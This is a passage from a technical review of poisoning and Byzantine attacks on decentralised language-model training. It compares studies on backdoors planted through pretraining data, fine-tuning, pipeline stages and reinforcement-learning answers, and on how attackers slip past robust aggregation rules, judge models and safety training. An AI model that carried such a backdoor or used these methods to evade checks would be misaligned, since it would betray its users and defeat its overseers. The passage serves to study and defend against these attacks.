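Hu and colleagues also tested smaller doses, training each model on roughly 25 tokens per parameter. In five such runs with 250 poisoned documents, across all three model sizes, the final agent never produced the command. This does not directly contradict Souly's result, because 250 of these short documents contain only about 50,000 tokens and Souly measured a simpler behaviour before post-training. A dose of 2,500 documents is closer to Souly's in tokens. With the rare-string trigger, it gave the 4-billion-parameter model a success rate of 1.4% within 32 attempts, or 0.07% per attempt. At the two smaller sizes, the same dose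 gave at most 0.1% within 32 attempts.

With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, the final success rates were:

- 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, where the poison made up 0.07% of the text;
- 20.8% at 1.7 billion, where it made up 0.025%;
- 0.8% at 4 billion, where it made up 0.01%.

Neither size nor share explains that sequence, and each figure comes from a single run. The middle figure is especially odd, because the 1.7-billion model did much better with 50,000 documents than its 4.0% average with 500,000 in the larger text collection. Differences between runs are evidently large, so the steady rise in the main experiment is much better evidence than any of these smaller tests. The main experiment also covers a different situation, in which the model grows while the amount of text stays fixed.

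### An experiment in which larger models kept less

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested a subtler attack, meant to make a model favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer praising the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained on clean text did so 51% to 57% of the time.

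They pretrained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter and then instruction-tuned them on clean data. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the score when it made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. The last column is the change after instruction tuning divided by the change before it.

| Parameters | Poisoned tokens | Added after pretraining | Added after instruction tuning | Share of the effect kept |
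|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 6 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 10 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 28 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five models absorbed the bias about equally in pretraining, but the larger ones lost more of it afterwards. The test used only 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies, so the difference between 0.9 and 2.6 points is probably noise. The overall decline is less likely to be noise, because Graf and colleagues saw it with three different ways of writing the poison.

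They set the poison as a share of the training data, but their figures also allow a rough test of whether the absolute amount matters more. The 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% trained on almost the same amount of poison, 260,000 and 284,000 tokens. Their scores, measured before instruction tuning, rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With about ten times as much poison, they rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The amount of poison predicts these results well, despite an elevenfold difference in model size and a tenfold difference in share.

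Other results match less closely. The 150-million-parameter model rose by 16.0 points on 600,000 poisoned tokens, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2 on 520,000. But on the whole, the pretraining half of this experiment supports Souly's conclusion. The disagreement with Hu and colleagues is about what happens after pretraining.

### Two comparisons with less to say about size

In 2024, Dillon Bowen and colleagues concluded from fine-tuning experiments that larger models were more susceptible to poisoned data, and later papers often cite them for this. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) did not find such a trend in *PoisonForge*. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the model to insert a chosen name, year, animal or place whenever it did a particular writing task. The task itself set off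 the behaviour, so the poison had no trigger phrase.

Across 864 combinations of model, task and poison design, model size had no statistically significant correlation with poisoning success after controlling for the other variables (rank correlation +0.05). The length of the text the model had to write, the task and the number of times each poisoned example repeated the chosen item all mattered more than model size.

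That correlation used only three size groups and pooled five model families. On the task that Sun and colleagues studied most closely, average success within the Qwen 2 family was 30.1% at 3 billion parameters, 37.1% at 7 billion, 52.2% at 14 billion and 47.6% at 32 billion. In Gemma 2 it fell slightly, from 38.4% at 2 billion to 35.8% at 9 billion. A modest size effect could therefore exist within some families without showing up in the pooled correlation.

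Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments at once while training models of 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. One experiment planted a backdoor that makes a model repeat its prompt, and it worked even in the smallest model. They report that the effects of such changes to the data generally grow with model size, but this finding covers several experiments, including ones on factual knowledge and leaked test questions, so it is only weak evidence of how fast backdoors strengthen with size.

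### Where the studies differ

| Study | Poison kept constant | Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Goal of the poison | Stage measured | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Number: 250 documents | 600 million to 13 billion | 20 | Gibberish after a trigger | End of pretraining | Little or none |
| Hu and colleagues, main runs | Rate and number: 0.1%, about 500,000 documents | 0.6 to 4 billion | 167 down to 25 | Run an attacker's program | After post-training | Success rises |
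| Hu and colleagues, smaller doses | Number: 50,000 documents | 0.6 to 4 billion | About 25 | Run an attacker's program | After post-training | No clear trend |
| Graf and colleagues | Rate: 0.1% | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 40 | Favour one company | Before and after instruction tuning | Flat before, weaker after |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | Rate and number: about 0.1% | 179 million to 2.7 billion | About 1,200 down to 78 | Repeat the prompt | End of pretraining | Works even at the smallest size |
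| Sun and colleagues | Number: 10 examples | 2 to 32 billion | Same 1,000 clean examples for all | Insert a chosen item | After fine-tuning | No significant trend |

The most likely reason poisoning success rose so steeply in Hu's main runs is that larger models had less text per parameter. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the 4-billion-parameter model had nearly seven times as many parameters per token as the 0.6-billion one. Larger models had the same advantage in the memorisation studies, which also kept the amount of text fixed. That advantage would disappear under the Chinchilla rule.

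But this doesn't explain why Graf's larger models kept less of the poison. Their text per parameter was constant, and the number of poisoned tokens rose twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, which should have helped the attacker. The form of the poison may be part of the reason. Graf and colleagues wrote it as questions and answers, which resembles the imitation chats that barely survived in Hu's experiments. Instruction tuning teaches a model a new way to answer questions, so it may overwrite learned answers more easily than facts stated in ordinary prose. Larger models may also learn more from the same instruction tuning, and so overwrite the poison more thoroughly.

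The attacks also have different goals. A preference between two companies competes with everything else the model has read about them, but clean text contains almost nothing that competes with a rare command after a particular path. No one has directly tested any of these explanations. A direct test would need one set of models, each trained on an amount of text proportional to its size, with both kinds of poison and the same post-training.

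The models tested are also small. Graf's largest has 1.3 billion parameters and Hu's has 4 billion, so either trend could flatten or reverse well before 70 billion.

### Normal scores on ordinary tests

A backdoor is hard to notice because it barely changes the model's other behaviour. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with a clean one on eight standard tests, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters scored 58.5% on average and clean ones 58.3%. Their poisoned agents never gave the malicious command in response to ordinary command-line requests. In Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, poisoned models differed from the originals by one point on average, and the chosen items appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks.

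Testing a model straight after pretraining can also miss a backdoor that will work later. In Hu's 4-billion-parameter models, the file-path trigger succeeded 30.2% of the time on average after pretraining, and only 1.3% of the time in one run. After the first stage of clean post-training, the average rose to 92.0% because the models had learned the chat format used in the tests. Anyone who checks a freshly pretrained model from an open run, as outsiders can with Covenant-72B, could therefore miss a backdoor that works once somebody turns the model into an assistant.

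### How much poison does it take to make a model worse?

Poison can also do harm without a trigger, by making a model's ordinary predictions worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this by training a poisoned model and a clean twin at each poisoning rate, with the same design, number of tokens and training schedule. They compared the two on clean text:

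Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

Δ is the relative loss of quality, so 0.05 means that perplexity is 5% higher. The results roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

Here ε is the share of training tokens that is poison, and *C* and *a* are fitted to the measurements. Surprisingly, the exponent *a* was not a whole number. If a little poison moves the parameters smoothly away from the best values for clean text, the loss should grow with ε², because near those values it rises with the square of the distance moved. Half as much poison would then do a quarter of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that a fractional exponent requires some abrupt feature in how training responds to poison. They suggest that it comes from rare but informative examples, which a model with limited training time only partly learns.

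The exponent *a* determines how much the damage shrinks when there is less poison. Cutting the poison a hundredfold reduces the damage tenfold if *a* = 0.5 and 10,000-fold if *a* = 2.

Taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line:

log Δ = log C + a · log ε

On a graph with logarithmic axes, *a* is the slope and log C is the intercept. Halder and colleagues found that both increased with model size. A higher intercept sounds like bad news for large models, but ε is a share and always less than 1, so raising it to a larger power gives a smaller number. The two lines cross where

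ε = (C_small / C_large)^(1 / (a_large − a_small))

As an invented example, suppose a small model has *C* = 1 and *a* = 0.5 and a large one has *C* = 2 and *a* = 0.7. At 10% poison, perplexity rises by 40% in the large model and 32% in the small one. At 0.1% poison, it rises by 1.6% in the large model and 3.2% in the small one. The lines cross at (1/2)⁵, or about 3% poison, and below that point the larger model is more robust.

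The share of training data that a web author can poison is almost certainly below any such crossing. At 0.00004% poison, the invented small model would lose about 0.06% and the large one about 0.006%. No ordinary test would detect either loss, which fits the normal scores of backdoored models. But the power law gives only weak evidence about tiny doses, because Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than studies of backdoors do. The slope and intercept also drifted during training, so a comparison between model sizes depends on the point in training. A backdoor can also succeed without any measurable loss of quality, so a model that loses less quality when poisoned doesn't necessarily resist backdoors better.

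### How training text reaches a decentralised run

A peer's text can come from a shared public collection, a portion of that collection assigned by the network, or the peer's own files. The source determines whether it matters to an attacker if poisoning requires a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents.

Graf and colleagues estimated how likely a comment posted under a web page is to end up in a public collection. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a large crawl. About 71.9% of the comments they simulated survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers apply. Together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. The researchers never posted anything on a real site, and sites with good protection against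 automated comments would lower that chance. They also note that projects which publish their sources and filtering tools make it easier for an attacker to prepare text that passes. An open network can hardly avoid this, because strangers need to know where to get the text.

Publishing the collection also lets outsiders search it for poison, before or after training. Filters tuned to strange text would catch gibberish more easily than false claims in ordinary prose. Some developers have a model rewrite training text to improve its quality. When Graf and colleagues did this, the rewriting removed the poison signal from gibberish documents but left about two-thirds of the false claims about companies meaningfully intact.

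A network can assign each peer its text, as Covenant's did, but the peer trains on its own machine, where nobody can see whether it has added or replaced documents. About 17 peers contributed to each round of Covenant-72B, so each handled about 6% of that round's text, some 60 times the 0.1% that researchers once thought an attacker needed. The possibility that a fixed number of documents is enough matters a great deal for an attacker who can only publish text on the web. A dishonest peer would have had enough text under either assumption, however large the model, and could also have corrupted its update without poisoning any text.

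A peer might not be able to plant a lasting backdoor in one round. The 420,000 poisoned tokens in Souly's experiments would make up only 3.6% of the nearly 12 million that a Covenant peer processed in a round, but in the Pythia experiments a short burst of poison faded under further clean training. The models in these experiments all trained in the usual way, with every processor working from the same parameters at each step, whereas Covenant's peers trained separately between rounds. Nobody seems to have tested whether training separately makes a backdoor easier or harder to plant.

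When participants train on their own private text, as hospitals would in a joint project, they can't inspect each other's data without giving up that privacy. Such projects usually fine-tune an existing model on modest amounts of data. In that setting, Sun and colleagues needed only 10 poisoned examples. Their attack averaged 43.1% success when they trained adapters and 4.7% when they trained every parameter, though they used a learning rate ten times higher for the adapters, which may account for some of the gap. If adapters are easier to poison even at equal learning rates, model size would matter indirectly, because fewer participants will be able to train all the parameters of a larger model and more of them will turn to adapters.

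## Can one participant do more damage to a larger model?

A dishonest peer can do damage without poisoned documents by altering the numbers it sends to the network. Researchers call a peer Byzantine if it may send anything, whether by fault or by intent. In theory, the usual defences let such a peer alter the result more as the number of parameters grows, but the best-known experiments used models with about a million parameters or fewer. For a run like Covenant-72B's, the cost of hardware probably matters more. Few people can afford the hardware to hold a copy of a very large model, so fewer can take part and each peer supplies a larger share of the result.

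### Why plain averaging fails

Under data parallelism, the simplest way to combine the peers' updates is to average them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine peer can then make the average come out as anything it likes. With *n* peers, let *S* be the sum of the other peers' updates and *U* the result the attacker wants. The attacker sends *n*U − S, and the average becomes

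(S + nU − S) / n = U

Suppose two honest peers want to change a parameter by 2 and by 4, and an attacker wants the average change to be −10. The attacker sends 3 × (−10) − (2 + 4) = −36, which makes the average −10. The proof covers every fixed weighted sum, so giving some peers more weight than others doesn't prevent the attack. It also holds for a model of any size.

An attacker has to know the other updates to steer the model to an exact target, but it could ruin the model without that knowledge by sending a very large update. A network can block this attack by limiting the size of updates, as the Covenant-72B network did by rescaling submissions relative to their median size. A bad update of ordinary size is harder to deal with.

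Robust aggregation means combining updates by a rule that limits the effect of bad ones. The main rules work like this:

- The median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle value, which is 2 in the example above. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to a set of updates. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, first average the updates in groups and then take the geometric median of the group averages. Their method tolerates Byzantine peers up to just under half of the total.
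- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one peer's whole update. If up to *f* of the *n* peers may be Byzantine, it adds up each update's squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest total.
- A norm limit shortens any update that exceeds a set length, and the network then averages as usual.

If a rule picked the update closest to all the others, two attackers could defeat it together. One could send an enormous update to drag the centre of the group away, and the other could place its update at the new centre. Krum avoids this by counting only each update's nearest neighbours, so it can cope with *f* attackers among *n* participants, provided that 2*f* + 2 is less than *n*.

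### Room to hide in a model with more parameters

Rules based on distance have a weakness that grows with the model. Honest peers train on different text, so their updates never agree exactly. Suppose that each parameter in an honest update differs from the true average by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and that the model has *d* parameters. The squared differences add up over all the parameters, so

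squared distance between two honest updates ≈ 2dσ²

Now suppose an attacker sends the true average with one parameter changed by an amount *c*. Its squared distance to an honest update is about dσ² + c². As long as *c* is below σ√d, the attacker's update looks no further away than an honest one. An honest update rarely moves any single parameter by more than 3σ or 4σ, but the attacker can move one by:

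- 1,000σ in a model with 1 million parameters;
- 100,000σ in a model with 10 billion;
- about 270,000σ in a model the size of Covenant-72B.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) argue in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that an attacker's room to make a hidden change grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of parameters. Going from a million parameters to ten billion would therefore give the attacker at least 100 times as much room. They also argue that a single attacker is enough, but in their experiments between 23% and 47% of the workers were malicious, and the models had only about 80,000 and 1 million parameters.

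The hundredfold figure assumes that σ is the same in both models. If honest updates instead had the same total length at both sizes, σ would be smaller in the larger model and the hidden change would be the same size in both. Relative to σ, the change would still be 100 times greater in the larger model. How much harm it did would then depend on how heavily that model relies on one parameter among ten billion, which can't be worked out from geometry alone.

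Krum's own proof has a similar dependence on size. It requires that

η · √d · σ < length of the true gradient

where η depends on the number of peers and attackers. For 20 peers and one attacker, η is about 6.5, so the total disagreement between an honest update and the true gradient must stay below about 15% of the gradient's length. With eight attackers, the most that Krum allows among 20 peers, the limit is about 3.5%. The condition guarantees that training makes progress, and Krum might work without it. Blanchard and colleagues point out that peers can reduce σ by training on larger batches, which divides it by the square root of the batch size. To offset a ten-thousandfold increase in parameters in this way, each peer would need a batch ten thousand times larger.

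El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan, a combined rule that guards against a huge change to a single parameter. It applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to choose a set of plausible updates, then takes a trimmed mean of that set for each parameter, which discards extreme values. But Bulyan tolerates fewer attackers than Krum, at most (*n* − 3)/4 among *n* participants.

### Small changes to every parameter

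An attacker can also spread the change across the whole model. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that shifting every parameter by about one standard deviation gets past trimmed means, Krum and Bulyan. Each altered value falls within the range of honest values, so trimming doesn't remove it.

Krum can even select the altered update over an honest one. If the attacker shifts every parameter by *z* standard deviations from the average, the squared distance from the altered update to an honest one is about (1 + z²)dσ², which is less than the 2dσ² between two honest updates whenever *z* is below 1. The number of parameters, *d*, cancels out of this comparison, so the attack does not need a large model. Size does make the outcome more certain, at least if parameters vary independently. In a small model, an honest update may lie closer to the others by chance, but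 these chance differences average out over billions of parameters.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on small image classifiers with 51 workers. The table shows results for the larger model, which had about a million parameters and classified 59.6% of images correctly without an attack. In the disruption test, a fifth of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. In the backdoor test, 12 of the 51 workers tried to make the model give a chosen answer whenever a small pattern appeared in the image.

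| Rule | Accuracy lost to disruption (share of normal accuracy) | Triggered images given the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |

Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift among the honest updates. If one peer in 20 shifts every parameter by one standard deviation, the average moves by only a twentieth of a standard deviation. But averaging has no defence against an attacker who sends larger numbers, and a stronger version of the backdoor succeeded against it every time on a simpler image task.

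Another result relevant to runs with few participants is that Krum's accuracy fell by a third when only 5% of the workers were corrupted. Krum uses a single peer's update each round, so a peer that would normally have a twentieth of the influence has all of it whenever Krum selects its update.

The attack depends on high variance between honest workers' gradients, as the published version of *A Little Is Enough* states explicitly. Anything that makes those gradients more alike leaves the attacker less to exploit.

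### Defences with a memory

All the rules so far judge each round separately, so an attacker can exploit them by pushing in the same direction every time. Honest errors are random and partly cancel, so after 100 rounds they have moved the model only about 10 times as far as in one round, while a constant push has moved it 100 times as far. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that attackers who coordinate across rounds can eventually make training diverge, even if the rule limits their influence in each round.

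Their remedy has two parts. Each worker first sends momentum, a running average of its own recent gradients, instead of the latest gradient:

momentum now = β × previous momentum + (1 − β) × new gradient

If the gradients' errors are independent, momentum multiplies their standard deviation by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)). With β = 0.9 that factor is 0.23, so the attacker has less than a quarter as much room. Momentum alone could not offset a hundredfold increase in room, because that would take a β of about 0.9998. This averages over roughly 5,000 steps, and the oldest gradients would have been computed on a model that has since changed.

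The second part is clipping around a reference point, usually the previous round's combined momentum. The network shortens any submission's difference from the reference to at most a limit τ and averages the results. One peer among *n* can then move the result by at most τ/*n*. But τ has to be roughly as large as the disagreement among honest peers, or clipping shortens their differences too. If σ stays constant, τ therefore also has to grow with √d.

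Later attacks targeted these defences. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) argues that the reference point also helps attackers, because the network broadcasts it to everyone. The paper's redesigned attack uses the broadcast momentum to get around clipping.

Momentum also relies on the same peers staying honest. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) simulated three workers over 3,000 rounds and changed which one was malicious during training. A worker that becomes honest again still carries the effects of its earlier malicious behaviour in its momentum, so several workers can be biased at the same time. Training drifted towards poor solutions under both mean and median aggregation, and stronger attacks made it drift further. Open networks are closer to this situation than experiments with a fixed list of workers are. Covenant-72B had about 24 active peers at a time but at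 least 70 over the whole run.

### Does every parameter count?

The square-root argument assumes that honest peers' updates vary equally in every direction. In practice, the updates might differ mostly along a few directions, for instance because some peers received more computer code and others more news. An attacker who pushes in one direction can hide only behind the honest variation in that direction, however many parameters the model has.

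Statisticians express this as an effective dimension:

effective dimension = total variance / largest variance in any one direction

If the variance is the same in all directions, the effective dimension equals the number of parameters. If it is spread equally over 100 directions and is close to zero elsewhere, the effective dimension is about 100, whether the model has a million parameters or ten billion.

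*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) divides robust rules into weak rules, whose error can grow with the square root of the number of parameters, and strong rules, whose error does not. It presents what it describes as the first strong rule whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of peers times the number of parameters, and reports that the rule still worked with 20% of the inputs corrupted. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) also claims to avoid error that grows with the number of parameters, for any number of attackers. No rule can withstand a dishonest majority using the updates alone, because that majority could imitate an honest one, so such a method also needs information that the network already trusts.

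*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) calculates that measuring disagreement between updates by its largest direction instead of its total can improve the guarantee by a factor of up to √d, where d is the number of model parameters. The gain is much smaller with few peers, and large models tend to have few. Twenty updates can differ from their average in at most 19 independent directions, so the largest of these holds at least a nineteenth of the total variance. The improvement is then at most √19, or about 4.4, even for a model with billions of parameters.

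Another approach, signSGD, discards the size of each change. Workers send only whether each parameter should go up or down, and the network follows the majority. Each worker has one vote per parameter, so it can change the outcome only where the others are almost evenly split. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) calculates how many Byzantine workers the method can tolerate, but lists very large models as an unresolved limitation, both for signSGD and for the standard theory of Byzantine-tolerant training.

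Computing time is a smaller obstacle to using these rules, at least when there are few peers. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) warns that the computing time of distance-based rules grows faster than the number of parameters, and proposes calculating each peer's reliability from a much smaller random projection of its update. Blanchard and colleagues, however, find that Krum's computing time grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Comparing every pair of 20 updates, each containing 72.7 billion numbers, takes 190 comparisons and roughly 4 × 10¹³ operations. One Covenant peer performed about 5 × 10¹⁸ training operations in each round, over 100,000 times as many.

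These calculations don't replace a test on a large language model. Covenant-72B has more than 70,000 times as many parameters as the larger model in Baruch's experiments. Its peers also compress their updates heavily, which changes the distances that several of the rules depend on.

### Fewer peers with larger shares

Under data parallelism, a larger model raises each peer's influence even if the aggregation rule stays the same. Covenant-72B averaged at most 20 submissions, each from a peer with at least eight B200s, so every peer supplied at least 5% of the average.

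The number of peers also determines how many attackers a robust rule can tolerate. These limits follow from the conditions for Krum and Bulyan:

| Peers in a round | Share of each peer | Attackers Krum tolerates | Attackers Bulyan tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 5% | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 1% | 48 | 24 |

With 20 peers, an attacker would have to run five of them to exceed Bulyan's limit, which would take 40 B200s. The rules can't detect whether five peers have the same owner, and in Covenant's case a blockchain identity didn't prove that a peer was run by a separate person.

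An attacker with a tenth of a network's GPUs, though, supplies about a tenth of the work whether the model is small or large. If the number of GPUs is fixed, a larger model instead reduces the number of independent updates available for comparison. Twenty Covenant peers need at least 160 GPUs. At a trillion parameters, each peer would need 88 GPUs, so the same 160 would support only one peer, and keeping 20 peers would require 1,760.

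The high cost of joining also keeps out casual attackers. Someone who could afford only one gaming card could attack a small data-parallel run but could not join Covenant's. The cost is less of a barrier to a wealthy attacker or a company that already owns servers, and such an attacker's contribution has more influence because there are fewer participants.

### A backdoor from the middle of a split model

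Splitting a model among peers lets them train one too large for any single peer's hardware, but it removes much of the protection that averaging gives. Under pipeline parallelism, every token passes through every stage. If only one peer holds a stage, the network has no other copy to compare or average it with.

Lin Lu and colleagues showed in 2024 that one node in a pipeline could poison a model by flipping the signs of its activations and sending back noise instead of gradients, but this crude attack is easy to notice because it visibly worsens the model's predictions. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, from the decentralised-training company Gensyn and several universities, tried a less conspicuous attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (April 2026).

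They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on conversations about finance. They divided it into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker only the second stage, so the attacker saw neither the text going into the model nor the text coming out. Before the joint training, the attacker took the public version of the model and trained only its own four layers to answer unsafe requests when the prompt contained a trigger word. During the joint training, it gradually mixed the resulting changes into its stage.

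Ersoy and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 8B, which classifies answers as safe or unsafe, to measure alignment. Adding the trigger word cut the share of safe answers from 80% to 6%. The 80% starting point partly reflects ordinary fine-tuning, because an unattacked model also gave unsafe answers to about 20% of the test prompts. The attack barely changed the loss on the finance task, so a network that monitored only training progress would probably have missed it.

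The finished model then received safety training to teach it to refuse unsafe requests. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the test prompts. When the attacker instead added all the changes at the beginning, the same safety training erased the backdoor. As in the experiments on poisoned documents, a behaviour reinforced throughout training appears to last longer than one added all at once.

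The result comes from one model size, so it doesn't show how the damage changes with size. The attacker held a quarter of the layers. If about fifty gaming cards shared Covenant-72B's 80 layers, each would hold only one or two, and nobody seems to have tested whether the attack works with so few. A larger model would also make the attack harder to prepare, because the attacker must run the rest of the public model while training its own stage. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights alone of a 72.7-billion-parameter model take up about 145 gigabytes. On the other hand, a pipeline with more stages has more places for an attacker, and every token passes through every stage.

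The attacker also needs the starting model, which participants normally have in open fine-tuning but not in pretraining from random weights. It must know which layers it holds too, although it could prepare for each possible stage with more work. Networks can reduce the risk by assigning several peers to each stage and combining their versions with a robust rule. Each peer's share of the combined result then depends on the number of copies of its stage, just as it depends on the number of peers under data parallelism.

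### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

Some decentralised projects share neither gradients nor activations. In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Peers can generate the answers separately and exchange them as text. The size of these messages doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so the square-root argument doesn't apply to them.

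A different weakness takes its place. The popular method GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several answers to one question. An answer with reward *r* gets the score

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training raises or lowers the probability of every word in the answer according to that one number. If a correct answer contains an unwanted sentence, the model learns the sentence along with the correct reasoning.

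In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems and programming tasks. Three honest nodes and one malicious node exchanged answers over 100 training rounds, and the researchers measured how often the honest models picked up the planted behaviour. They also tried two defences. In the token check, the honest peers tested whether each word was among the 50 most likely at that point according to the shared model. In the judge defence, a separate 14-billion-parameter model reviewed every answer and rejected suspicious ones.

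| Planted behaviour | Effect on honest models | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the reasoning | Almost 100% of answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Treating 2 + 2 as 5 | About 90% | Did not stop it | Models learned it, then unlearned it after round 50 |
| Importing the attacker's code library | Just over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | Answers more than twice as long | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

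The attack also worked when the researchers withheld the correct answers from the peers, because the malicious peer could usually use the model to work them out. When all peers answered the same questions, the attack failed if the malicious peer supplied only a very small share of the answers, but lowering that share hardly weakened the attack when each peer chose its own questions, because the malicious peer then wrote every answer in its group.

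Blagoev and colleagues repeated the attacks on models with 3 billion parameters. The success rate still exceeded 50% after 20 rounds, but most attacks took longer to work than in the smaller models. The code attack succeeded about as often as before, while the attack that lengthened answers was much more successful, perhaps because larger models can sustain longer chains of reasoning.

They attribute the delay to better honest answers, and the formula shows why. In a group of 12 answers, suppose the attacker supplies three correct ones and the honest peers get all nine of theirs wrong. The average reward is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73. If the honest peers get six of their nine right, the average rises to 0.75 and the advantage falls to 0.58. The group now contains two correct honest answers for each poisoned one, so the model learns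 good reasoning mostly from answers without the planted text. A larger model should therefore resist for longer if it starts out more skilled at the particular task, but the attacker would regain the advantage on problems too hard for it. The experiment compared only two model sizes, both small, on laboratory machines connected by fast links.

A larger judge was not reliably better either. Blagoev and colleagues tested judges of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on poisoned and good answers. The 32-billion model accepted 1.2% of the answers with false arithmetic but 37% of those with the irrelevant phrase, compared with 1.5% and 3.8% for the 14-billion model. The larger model seems to have checked the mathematics but missed the irrelevant text. The 14-billion model was stricter overall and rejected a quarter of the good answers.

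Blagoev and colleagues suggest from these results that a 14-billion-parameter judge is enough for training a model of any size. That seems plausible for catching a stray phrase, but their test used school arithmetic. A judge may miss a subtle error in work that it could not have done itself, and networks that train larger models will usually want to train them on harder problems. Blagoev and colleagues also tried using the trained model as its own judge, which would keep the two equally capable, but the model received no reward for catching bad answers and ended up accepting all of them.

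## Does proving that training was done correctly get harder with size?

A judge model or an aggregation rule can only check whether a submission looks reasonable, not whether the peer ran the assigned calculation on the assigned text. The most direct way to verify that is re-execution, which means computing a training step again and comparing the results. Re-execution takes about as much computation as the training it checks, whatever the size of the model. But the checker needs more powerful hardware as the model grows, and a fixed number of random checks is less likely to find a few corrupt rounds in a longer run. Several methods reduce the work, but their published tests used much smaller models than Covenant-72B.

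### Doing the work again

To repeat a step, a checker needs the model as it was before the step, the optimiser's records, the same training text and the same settings. Re-running all the submissions in a Covenant-72B round would take about 17 more servers as powerful as the peers' own, one for each submission. A validator with one such server could re-run about 6% of them.

Under the Chinchilla rule, training computation rises with the square of model size. A checker with enough computing power to repeat a tenth of the training of a 10-billion-parameter model could therefore repeat only a thousandth of the training of a 100-billion-parameter one.

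Memory is a stricter limit, because a checker who can't fit the model can't repeat even one step. At a trillion parameters, the checker would need 88 GPUs, as many as the peer. With pipeline parallelism, a checker can repeat one stage on a computer the size of a single peer's, but also needs the activations and gradients that entered that stage. At Covenant's width and batch size, these would come to about 13 gigabytes per step, and the neighbouring peers would have to supply them honestly.

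### Why two honest computers disagree

The simplest way to compare results is to compare their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. Two honest peers with different GPUs will usually get different hashes, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between GPUs.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. GPUs split long sums among many threads, and the split depends on the number of cores, the memory and how the numbers are laid out in that memory.

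Checkers can either force every computer to add in the same order or accept small differences in the results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach with a software library called RepOps. Multiplying two matrices means computing many separate sums. RepOps lets the GPU compute those sums in any order or at the same time, but adds the terms within each sum in a fixed order. This leaves some of the GPU's capacity idle. The table shows the extra time compared with ordinary software.

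| Model | Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | Training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama 3.1, 1 billion | Training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama 3.1, 1 billion | Training | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fine-tuning with adapters | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

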